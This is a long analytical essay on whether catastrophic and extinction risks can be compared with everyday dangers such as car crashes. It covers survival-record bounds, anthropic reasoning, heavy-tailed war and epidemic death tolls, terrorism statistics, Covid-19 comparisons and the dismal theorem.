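*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either, and that people who refuse to give numbers end up using words like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also make it easier to see when opinions change. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened. That is a good reason to write forecasts down, but a weaker reason to trust one about extinction, because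 success with invasions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are both perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse of the two. Instead of estimating a probability, a team at RAND worked out in detail how AI could cause human extinction, as one of its members explains in Scientific American. Their method may show where precautions would help, but it doesn't produce a figure to compare with road deaths.

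### The claim that extinction is likelier than a car crash

In 2016 several publications compared human extinction with car crashes as a cause of death, and rated extinction the more likely of the two. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) supplied the figure in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote that the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, had "suggested" a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. A full-page extract added that, if this estimate was correct, a typical person was more than five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. On 29 April, Robinson Meyer centred an article in *The Atlantic* on the claim, under the title "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely".

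The arithmetic is simple. About 1 in 9,395 Americans died in a crash each year, so the ratio of the two risks was

0.001 ÷ (1/9,395) ≈ 9.4.

"More than five times" was therefore an understatement. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* put the ratio at "at least 9.5 times". Geier's Fortune article, *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (2016), extended the comparison to longer periods. A 0.1 per cent annual risk gives a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. Geier gave the lifetime risk of dying in a crash as 1 in 120, "or a 1.2% chance", although 1 in 120 is about 0.8 per cent.

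The main problem was the 0.1 per cent figure, which Stern had never offered as an estimate of the risk. The risk consultant Peter Sandman, a co-author of the CMA manual, recounts in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that a critic on Tumblr pointed this out. The Review declined to give less weight to the welfare of people in the distant future merely because they come later, but it allowed for the possibility that something might wipe out humanity before they were born. It used 0.1 per cent as an assumption to represent that possibility in its model. Taken literally, the figure would give humanity only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years.

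The Global Priorities Project published an erratum that accepted the criticism and linked to it. *The Atlantic* rewrote its article and added a note explaining that it had presented a modelling assumption as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The note misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction a year, ten times too high. Sandman says such confusions are common. In 2004 an economist at the Centers for Disease Control used a program to calculate deaths from a flu pandemic under a set of assumptions. The result was 2 to 7.4 million, which the press reported as the agency's prediction.

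Sandman thinks the report's main point still holds. People take precautions against car crashes although they know they will probably never die in one, so a low probability is no reason to neglect extinction. That argument is right, and it doesn't depend on Stern's estimate. But the report's ranking of extinction as likelier than a fatal crash is unsupported, because nobody had shown which was more likely. The crash figure is still useful for comparison. The average American's annual risk of dying in a car crash, 1 in 9,395, comes to about 1.1 per cent over a century, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction this century above that must also think that extinction threatens the average American more than car crashes do.

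The definition of a global catastrophe also included any event that killed at least a tenth of the world's population. According to Sandman, only two events in history have met this standard, both pandemics. If the 0.1 per cent had referred to events that killed exactly a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in one would have been 0.01 per cent a year, almost the same as the risk of dying on the road.

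### What a clean record shows

Time without a catastrophe is evidence about how likely it is, and we can calculate how much. Suppose that an event has the same probability *p* every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often look for the value at which the luck would be 1 in 20:

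(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an event has not happened in n years, the 95 per cent upper bound on its annual probability is about 3/n. The world has gone about 80 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, which gives a bound of 3/80, or 3.75 per cent a year. The record is therefore just about compatible with an annual risk that would produce a nuclear war every 27 years on average.

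The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule that gives a single estimate instead of an upper limit. He began by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* years without the event, each value counts in proportion to how well it fits the record, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average value of *p* is then

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 80 years this is 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent.

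Treating 1.2 per cent like a measured death rate would be a mistake. With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives every conceivable event a probability of one half. For a hundred unrelated disasters that haven't happened in 80 years, the rule implies a 71 per cent chance that at least one will happen next year, which is hard to believe when none has happened so far. The rule works tolerably well when we know nothing except the record, but we usually know more. The upper bound doesn't depend on Laplace's starting assumption, but it excludes only high probabilities, and the true probability may be zero.

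For an event that would kill everyone, these figures are also each person's annual risk, so we can compare them directly with the road risk of 1 in 9,395.

| Years without the event | Upper bound | Laplace's rule | Upper bound ÷ road risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 82 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 1,002 | 28 |
| 28,185 | 1 in 9,395 | 1 in 28,187 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 200,002 | 0.14 |

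It would take about 28,000 years without the event, several times the length of recorded history, to bring the upper bound down to the road risk. The estimate from Laplace's rule falls to that level after about 9,400 years. If a danger has existed for 80 years without killing us, we can be fairly confident that it is less than 350 times as great as the danger of driving, but we can't conclude from that record that it is smaller.

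Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), with miles in place of years. At the time, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that human drivers covered. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover

3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A company in a hurry can use a thousand cars and finish in fifteen months, because all the cars run the same system and every mile counts. With human extinction there is only one world to observe, and it supplies one year of evidence per year.

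The calculation also assumes that the probability never changes. The risk of nuclear war was presumably not the same in 1946, when one country had a handful of bombs, as in the 1980s, when two had tens of thousands. An average over those years may be a poor guide to the coming one. The count of zero leaves out close calls too. A driver who has never crashed but has twice woken up on the wrong side of the road is probably more likely to crash than his clean record suggests.

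### No detectable risk

People have long argued in debates over chemicals and radiation that if something causes no detectable risk, it causes no unacceptable risk. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, considered this the most dangerous of the seven myths, and later named it the *ostrich's fallacy*. He quotes the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation-safety specialists, which advised against giving numerical estimates of risk for low doses because "zero health effects is the most likely outcome".

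Hansson's example of the three substances showed that an effect can be undetectable and still kill people. He also worked out how large such an effect could be. As a rough rule, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is at least a tenth of the disease's ordinary rate. The lifetime risk of dying of heart disease or lung cancer is about 10 per cent, so a substance could add about one percentage point without anyone noticing. Most proposals for the level below which a lethal risk stops mattering are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and hardly any are above 1 in 10,000. The smallest increase that scientists can reliably detect is therefore about 100 to 10,000 times larger than these proposed levels.

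If everyone in the United States were exposed to a substance that added one percentage point to their lifetime risk of fatal illness, it would kill about 3.4 million of the people now alive, or around 43,000 a year, which is more than die on the roads. Road deaths are so well known partly because their cause is rarely in doubt, so they are a misleading yardstick for dangers whose victims look like ordinary patients.

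For catastrophes that have not happened, the gap is about as large but has a different cause. Eighty years without such an event cannot rule out an annual risk below 3.75 per cent, which is 350 times the risk of dying on the road. A catastrophe with a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone each year would be nearly 50 times as dangerous as driving, but would still have about a two in three chance of not happening in 80 years.

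This doesn't show that an undetected risk exists, and most substances are probably harmless at ordinary doses. Hansson recommends two ways of closing the gap. Scientists can study how a substance might cause harm, such as what it does to cells, instead of waiting until they can count deaths. Regulators can also add a safety margin to allow for what the studies would have missed. He wants both together, because precaution without science leads to the wrong priorities. Asteroids show how much understanding a mechanism can help. No one has seen an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because it concerns a purely physical system. They don't expect the method to work for AI, where the outcome depends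 on technological progress and on how people govern it.

### When a long record does reassure

*Homo sapiens* has survived every asteroid, volcanic eruption and natural plague for at least 200,000 years. From that record, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall concluded in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019) that the annual probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The much longer record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests a figure below 1 in 870,000.

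Even the most cautious of these bounds is lower than the American road risk, so the second premise of the argument from everyday deaths is true for natural extinction. The bounds cover natural dangers nobody has thought of yet, since our ancestors must have survived those too. They are also consistent with the geological record. *Extinction of the human species* counts five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, or one every 100 million years on average. Stern's 0.1 per cent would be far too high as an estimate of natural risk, because at that rate the chance of humans lasting 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 10⁸⁷.

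Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their result offers no such guarantee about risks our ancestors did not face. A survival record is evidence about a danger only from the time the danger began, so the years before a weapon existed don't show that it is safe. Humanity has survived about 200,000 years of volcanoes but only about 80 of nuclear weapons, and far fewer of engineered viruses.

Old dangers can change as well. People have always had plagues, but an infected traveller can now cross an ocean in hours instead of months. Crowded cities and air travel may make a natural disease more dangerous than it was in the past, while vaccines and hospitals make it less so. The long record is good evidence about asteroids, because human activity doesn't affect how often they hit the Earth, but it is weaker evidence about pandemics.

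### Evidence from survivors

Another objection to relying on a record without catastrophes is that only survivors can read it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes catastrophes look rarer than they are. They called the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*.

Suppose that half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe at some point in their history, and that it kills everybody nine times out of ten. There will still be people on the 500 planets that escaped it and on 50 of the others. Only 50 of these 550 planets, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. If their historians took this as the frequency, they would put the probability of a catastrophe at 9 per cent instead of 50 per cent. If the catastrophe always killed everybody, no planet with living historians would have one in its past.

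The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The historians wrongly take their own survival for granted and look only at the record. Survival is evidence too, because people are more likely to survive in a universe where catastrophes are rare. Suppose catastrophes strike half of all planets in a dangerous universe and 1 in 100 in a safe one. The chance that a planet is inhabited today with no catastrophe in its past is then 50 per cent in the dangerous universe and 99 per cent in the safe one. So people who are alive and have a clean record have evidence that favours the safe universe by about two to one. If they take their survival for granted, the clean record has a probability of 91 per cent in the dangerous universe and 99.9 per cent in the safe one, so it hardly favours either.

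An older example from the philosopher John Leslie makes Thomas's side more plausible. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could never have observed the other outcome, but it would be very odd for him to conclude that the misses need no explanation. He has good reason to think the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat evidence of one's own existence, and some of their theories allow for a shadow.

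The disagreement matters most for extinction. If we must take our survival as given, a clean record is no evidence of how likely events that leave no survivors are, and the 3/*n* bound is no use for them. The disagreement matters much less for a nuclear war that would leave many people alive. It also matters less for estimates of natural risk than one might fear, because some of the evidence comes from other species. Mammal species that died out left fossils, and so did several of our close relatives. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of survivorship bias and concluded that it was unlikely to change their bounds much. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem for catastrophes that destroy whole planets by considering when the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe was likely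 to have happened, and the Earth formed rather late. They put the upper bound at about one catastrophe in a billion years.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some estimates of catastrophic risk are far lower than any record could support, because they rest on theory. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain why such estimates deserve less trust than their size suggests. An expert who calculates a probability of one in a billion has really calculated the probability *if the argument is sound*. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a slip in the arithmetic. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

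P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose an expert's argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, one argument of this kind in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and without the argument we would put the risk at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is about one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. An independent check of the argument could therefore improve the estimate far more than a more precise calculation would.

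Mistakes of this sort happen in good laboratories. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of fifteen million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play almost no part in the reaction. Hansson thinks that ordinary people who distrust experts may be responding to the same problem. For somebody who cannot check the calculation, the chance that the experts made a mistake may well be the largest part of the risk.

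Even if an argument is flawed, the catastrophe may still not happen. The total probability depends heavily on the probability we would assign without the argument. If that were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. Nobody can look up the probability we should assign, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. They conclude that anyone who allows for such errors is guessing. That seems fair, but leaving the errors out is an even bolder guess, because it sets their probability at zero.

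The possibility of a mistake affects high estimates much less than very low ones. If somebody argues for a 10 per cent risk, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is worthless and the real risk is nil, the estimate falls only to 9 per cent. The possibility of a mistake can raise an estimate of one in a billion a thousandfold. The 10 per cent estimate may still be poor, because the argument for it may be far more than 10 per cent likely to be wrong.

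Claiming that a catastrophe is no more dangerous than the roads requires much less certainty than Kent demanded of the colliders, because the risk has to be below 1 in 9,395 a year rather than 1 in 10¹⁵. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the reassuring argument is wrong, and that we would put the annual risk at 1 per cent if it were. The possibility of error then contributes 1 in 10,000 a year, just under the road risk. Competent people can sometimes produce an argument that is 99 per cent reliable, but it has to be about the catastrophe in question, and counting last year's car deaths does not help them make it.

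## Why average death tolls mislead when rare events dominate

A prediction that American road deaths in 2025 would match the previous year's 39,254 would have been only 7 per cent too high. The same method would have greatly underestimated deaths from war in 1914 or from influenza in 1918.

Because crashes are numerous and almost independent of one another, chance typically moves the yearly road toll by only about its own square root. For 36,640 deaths that is

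√36,640 ≈ 191,

or half of one per cent. (The true figure is slightly higher, since some crashes kill several people.) The fall of 2,614 deaths between 2024 and 2025 was far too large to be luck, so the roads or the driving must have changed.

Now suppose that some event would kill a billion people, and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any year. Its expected deaths are

1,000,000,000 × 1/500 = 2,000,000 a year,

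well above the 1.16 million people who die on the world's roads. But the chance that 50 years pass without it is

(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Nine out of ten 50-year records would therefore show an average of zero deaths a year. The tenth would usually contain one event and show an average of 20 million, ten times too many. No record of that length could give an average near two million. Most people who compared their record with the road toll would decide that the roads were the greater danger, and they would be wrong. (The 3/*n* bound would at least warn them that the annual probability could be as high as 6 per cent.)

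### Power laws

Real wars and epidemics come in all sizes, and their tolls are *heavy-tailed*, which means that rare, very large events account for much of the total. The usual model is a *power law*. If *m* is the smallest toll under consideration, the probability that an event kills at least *x* people is

P(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α.

α is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Events at least ten times as large are a hundred times as rare if α is 2, but only about three times as rare if α is 0.5.

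The mean is finite only if α is above 1. Events that kill ten times as many people are then more than ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds less to the expected toll than the step before it, and the mean is *m* × α/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, each step adds at least as much as the one before, so the mean is infinite and the average of a growing record never converges.

A sample average can be nearly useless even when the true mean is finite. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, give the example of a power law with α of about 1.13, under which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. An average from this distribution would need about 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

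Short records of war and disease usually lack the largest events, so average death tolls calculated from them are usually too low. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that American heights followed a power law with the present average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people in random order would meet a long run of tiny ones and put the average much too low until they reached a giant.

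### Estimates for wars and epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that had each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled each toll to the present world population. The tolls fitted a power law with an infinite mean, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than there are. They therefore transformed the tolls so that ordinary ones hardly changed, while a toll equal to the world's population became infinite. They fitted a power-law tail to the transformed figures, converted the result back and calculated the mean. They call this the *shadow mean*, and it allows for wars larger than any on record.

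For wars that killed at least 145,000 people in today's terms, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. Leaving out a random tenth of the large wars barely changed the tail exponent. But the shadow mean also depends on the weaker assumption that the same pattern continues up to the death of everybody, when no war in the data killed more than 19 per cent of humanity. The result is good evidence that the recorded average is unreliable, but the figure of 36.9 million is much less certain.

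Cirillo and Taleb were partly answering the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, who argue that war has declined, citing the "long peace" since 1945. In the historical record, wars that killed more than five million people began 93 years apart on average, so 70 years without one is not unusual.

Clauset tested the long peace on narrower and more reliable data, the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Until 1939, a war with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began every six years or so. From 1940, one began every 13 years or nearly so. Clauset kept the dates of the wars but repeatedly gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the whole record. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years as peaceful as the real one. The present pattern would have to last for roughly a century after 2003 before he could rule out luck. Clauset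 grants that any such test is weak with so few large wars, so the result is not evidence that the danger has stayed the same. He also grants that other research gives reasons to think alliances and trade have made war less likely.

The records for epidemics are thinner. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) uses 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million, and allowing for unrecorded extremes raised it to 7 million. The paper's tail exponent of 0.62 is estimated from the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the paper's figures do not establish that the uncapped mean is infinite.

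The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed the power law itself. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted the same 72 epidemics with a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve and the mean is always finite. Data he simulated from this distribution looked just like the real data, and a power law fitted equally well only for the 21 largest epidemics.

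Corral's criticism matters to statisticians, but it doesn't make past averages a reliable guide. His fitted curve, cut off at the world population of 2020, has a mean of about 11 million deaths per epidemic. That is more than twice the recorded average and higher than Cirillo and Taleb's corrected figure. Even when the mean is finite, a heavy tail can make the average of a short record far too low.

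*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) gives another estimate, based on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It leaves out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments changed their course. It measures each epidemic by the share of the world's population it killed per year.

| Estimate | Size measured by | Tail exponent | Effect of each tenfold step in size on expected toll |
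|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb, wars | Deaths, scaled to today's population | 0.63 | × 2.4 |
| Clauset, wars between states | Battle deaths | 0.53 | × 3.0 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics | Deaths | 0.62 | × 2.4 |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemics | Share of humanity killed per year | 0.71 | × 1.9 |

All four exponents are below 1, so on these estimates each tenfold increase in the size of an event adds two or three times as much to the expected death toll as the previous increase, until the toll reaches the size of the population.

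Marani and colleagues also found that the number of epidemics per year had varied ninefold, so the past average may be a poor guide even with a long record. In their model, a pandemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–20 was likely to occur once every 91 years at the time, and once every 400 years now. That pandemic killed perhaps 32 million people, about 1.7 per cent of humanity. The same share today would be about 140 million people, which averages 350,000 deaths a year over 400 years, less than a third of the road toll. Whether pandemics as a whole kill more people than roads on average therefore depends mainly on how often we should expect one worse than that of 1918.

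### Terrorists and bathtubs

Newspaper columnists often point out that Americans are more likely to drown in the bath than to die in a terrorist attack. Mueller and Stewart defend the comparison in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018). They count about six deaths a year from Islamist terrorism in the United States since the attacks of 11 September 2001, an annual risk of 1 in 50 million. In 2011, 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs, a risk of 1 in 725,000.

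The average annual death toll from terrorism in the United States depends heavily on a single day, September 11, 2001. Terrorists of all kinds killed 3,463 people in the country between 1970 and 2016, and 2,982 of them died in 2001. The average is 74 deaths a year with 2001 included and about ten without it. An analyst with 31 years of records at the end of 2000 would have found an average of about 12 deaths a year. The toll in 2001 was about 250 times that.

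Taleb objects that average death tolls mislead when rare events dominate, and the journalist Justin Fox took up his objection in BloombergQuint's *Stop telling me how dangerous my bathtub is*. Bathtub deaths hardly change from year to year, but a few extreme attacks account for most deaths from terrorism, so even 50 years of data may not be enough to predict the next year. Baruch Fischhoff, whose survey had cast doubt on Starr's method, told Fox that "people who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong". Critics also say that deaths are only part of the harm. Mosaic's *Terrorist Attacks Are Not at All Like Household Accidents* (2017) quotes the columnist Janan Ganesh: "Bathroom deaths could multiply by 50 without a threat to civil order."

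Mueller and Stewart answer that tornado deaths also vary by up to twentyfold from year to year, yet people analyse them sensibly. They accuse Taleb of selection bias, because he discusses the shocks that changed history and ignores those that did not. They regard the 2001 attacks as an aberration, since hardly any other terrorist attack has done a tenth as much damage. They also recall alarming forecasts, such as the physicist Richard Garwin's 2007 estimate of a 20 per cent chance each year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city.

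If the risk had been 20 per cent a year, as Garwin forecast, the chance of getting through the next 11 years without an explosion would have been only about 9 per cent, so the lack of one is evidence that his estimate was too high. But 11 years is too short to tell an annual risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. If such a bomb killed 100,000 people, the higher risk would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than twice the bathtub toll, and the lower one would mean ten. Tornadoes are a poor comparison because nobody thinks one could kill a million people.

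Mueller and Stewart have a better reason to think the worst attacks improbable, which does not rely on averages or comparisons with bathtub deaths. To build a nuclear bomb, terrorists would have to obtain closely guarded material, trust corrupt collaborators, equip a workshop with skilled staff and move a heavy device into place without anyone noticing. Most of the people caught plotting attacks in the United States were incompetent.

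The two also calculate that American spending on counterterrorism would have had to save 11,797 lives a year to begin to be justified. If death tolls from attacks have a heavy tail, this is less absurd than it sounds next to six deaths a year, because preventing one attack per century that would have killed 1.2 million people would be enough. Someone who defends the spending on those grounds still has to show that such an attack would otherwise happen about once a century and that the spending would stop it.

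### Covid-19 in miles driven

In the spring of 2020, people began comparing Covid-19 with traffic. IEDM's *COVID-19 and Car Accidents* (2020), from a Canadian think tank, repeated a report's claim that people under 65 were not much more likely to die of Covid than in a car accident. The report drew on work by the Stanford professor John Ioannidis and colleagues, who calculated the average daily risk of death from Covid for people under 65 in 24 places with severe outbreaks, over the period when the outbreak was killing people. They then calculated how far someone would have to drive each day to run the same risk. The distance was between 13 and 101 miles in 17 of the places, and between 143 and 668 miles in the other seven.

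Even the lower range is not entirely reassuring, because at the American rate for 2025, driving 101 miles carries about 1.1 micromorts, nearly four times the average American's daily risk on the roads. Still, the conversion could have helped a healthy 30-year-old decide how worried to be that spring. It misled people when they used it to judge how dangerous the epidemic was, because an epidemic can grow.

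American roads kill about 100 people a day. Suppose that a new disease also kills 100 people a day, and that its deaths double every four days. Four weeks later, after seven doublings, it kills

100 × 2⁷ = 12,800 people a day,

while the roads still kill about 100. One fatal crash does not cause two more the following week. Taleb and colleagues therefore call road risk *additive* and the risk from an infectious disease *multiplicative*. They point out that if a thousand more people than usual die, the cause is almost certainly the epidemic and not a run of bad luck on the roads, even if the two risks looked equal for each person.

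Multiplication also helps to explain where heavy tails come from. If deaths in the example doubled every three and a half days instead of every four, there would be eight doublings in four weeks, and twice as many daily deaths at the end. A small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the toll. Taleb and colleagues show what happens if the total growth *r* over some period varies in a well-behaved way, with the probability of exceeding any value *s* equal to e^(−*λs*). The toll is proportional to e^*r*, so

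P(e^*r* > *x*) = P(*r* > ln *x*) = e^(−*λ* ln *x*) = *x*^(−*λ*).

This is a power law with tail exponent *λ*. Extreme tolls are not very rare, even though extreme values of *r* are. The formula is a simplification, because real epidemics slow down as people become immune or more careful, but it explains why a history of modest outbreaks does not rule out an enormous one.

Ioannidis and Taleb also argued about forecasting, though they agreed that most forecasts of the pandemic had been poor. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, blamed bad data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other things. In March 2020 Ioannidis had complained that governments were making decisions without reliable data. Taleb and colleagues replied that single-number forecasts of a heavy-tailed toll are worthless however good the data. They also argued that uncertainty is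 a reason to act sooner, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off before take-off. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts are close to useless, and added that forecasting the whole range of outcomes is very hard.

The passenger's choice is easy because they lose little by getting off. People lose a great deal when schools and businesses close, so doubt alone is not enough to decide whether to close them. Taleb and colleagues partly allow for this by limiting their rule to multiplicative risks that threaten a whole system, and by preferring early, cheap measures, such as border quarantines and masks, to lockdowns, which they describe as the result of having acted too late.

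Ioannidis and colleagues also accused Cirillo and Taleb of selection bias, arguing that history must contain tens of millions of outbreaks with only a couple of deaths. That would be a strong objection if the question were how likely a newly discovered virus is to cause a pandemic. But by March 2020 Covid had already killed thousands of people, so it belonged among the epidemics Cirillo and Taleb had studied.

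The recorded death toll from COVID-19 was about 640,000 by 25 July 2020 and 3.5 million after 72 weeks of the pandemic. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a WHO estimate of about 15 million excess deaths, direct and indirect, in 2020 and 2021. That is more than six times the number of people who die on the world's roads in two years. Recorded deaths in the United States passed one million, as many as would die on US roads in 27 years at the 2025 rate.

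This toll shows how quickly a comparison based on deaths so far can go out of date. It does not refute the calculation by Ioannidis and colleagues, which was about people under 65 in the first wave, and one pandemic does not confirm any particular tail exponent. Taleb and colleagues insist that the toll so far also reflects what people did to limit it, and nobody observed what would have happened without those efforts.

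### The dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues go further and call it an error to weigh costs against benefits when survival is at stake. They support this by citing the *dismal theorem*, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in a 2009 paper on climate change. Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, society should be willing to give up any share of its present income to have a little more in the worst possible futures.

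The theorem needs a heavy tail and people who dislike poverty very strongly. Suppose that each time income halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable, a common assumption in economics. Suppose also that each further halving is half as likely as the one before. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then a sum in which every term is twice the previous one:

*p* × 4 + (*p*/2) × 16 + (*p*/4) × 64 + … = 4*p* + 8*p* + 16*p* + …

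The sum is infinite no matter how small the first probability *p* is. The same problem arises in Buffon's coin-tossing game, except that the game involves ever larger prizes instead of ever greater poverty.

Weitzman expected a heavy tail because scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. They have to estimate both the most likely response and how far the true one might be from it. Even if the possible responses followed a bell curve, not knowing its width would make extreme outcomes more probable than any single bell curve allows. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. An analyst can make the sum finite by assuming a limit to how bad things can get, such as a finite value for the survival of humanity, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit, for which there is hardly any evidence. Weitzman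 complained that ordinary cost-benefit studies hide this dependence by leaving out the extremes.

William Nordhaus, who had built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but argued that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Besides a heavy tail, it requires the value of an extra dollar to grow without limit as income approaches zero. That assumption implies that society should pay almost any price to remove even the tiniest chance of losing everything, yet no society does this to prevent asteroid impacts. People can also learn that the climate is responding badly and change their policies before the worst happens.

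Nordhaus seems right that an infinite expected loss is no use for making decisions. It would justify unlimited spending on asteroids, pandemics and the climate, with no way to divide the money among them. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is still hard when tails are heavy. An event with a 1 in 500 annual chance of killing a billion people has a finite expected toll, and an analyst who knew that chance could work out how much to spend on preventing it. But with only an uneventful 50-year record, she could not tell that risk from one of 1 in 50,000, for which the right amount might be a hundred times smaller.

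## Whether many deaths at once count for more, and why they get less care

An analyst who knew the probability of every possible death toll would still have to decide how bad each toll was. Comparing risks by expected deaths treats 1,000 deaths as 1,000 times as bad as one. On that view, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die is as bad as the certain death of one person, and a catastrophic risk with the same expected deaths as road accidents is as bad as road accidents. Many people reject this, though they disagree about whether the catastrophic risk or the everyday deaths are worse.

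### Three shapes of curve

Write *p*(*n*) for the probability that *n* people die, and *f*(*n*) for how bad *n* deaths are, counting no deaths as 0 and one death as 1. The badness of a risk is then a sum over all the possible tolls:

Σ *p*(*n*) *f*(*n*) = *p*(1) *f*(1) + *p*(2) *f*(2) + *p*(3) *f*(3) + …

One certain death scores 1. The small chance of 1,000 deaths scores 0.001 × *f*(1,000), which depends on the shape of *f*.

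| Shape of *f* | Example | *f*(1,000) | Score of a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | *n* | 1,000 | 1 |
| Convex (steeper as *n* grows) | *n*² | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Concave (flatter as *n* grows) | √*n* | about 32 | about 0.03 |

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) name three attitudes toward spreading the possible death tolls further apart while keeping expected deaths the same. People with *catastrophe aversion* dislike the wider spread, so their *f* is convex. People who are *catastrophe accepting* prefer it, and people who are *catastrophe neutral* are indifferent.

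Even a slight bend in the curve matters when one death toll is much larger than the other. Suppose again that a catastrophe has a 1 in 9,300 chance each year of killing all 341.8 million Americans, which gives it the same expected deaths as American roads. Calling it "no worse than driving" assumes that *f*(*n*) is proportional to *n*. If *f*(*n*) is instead *n*¹·², the catastrophe is about 51 times as bad as the same number of separate road deaths. If *f*(*n*) is *n*⁰·⁸⁴, which fits one experiment on road accidents, it is only about a twenty-third as bad.

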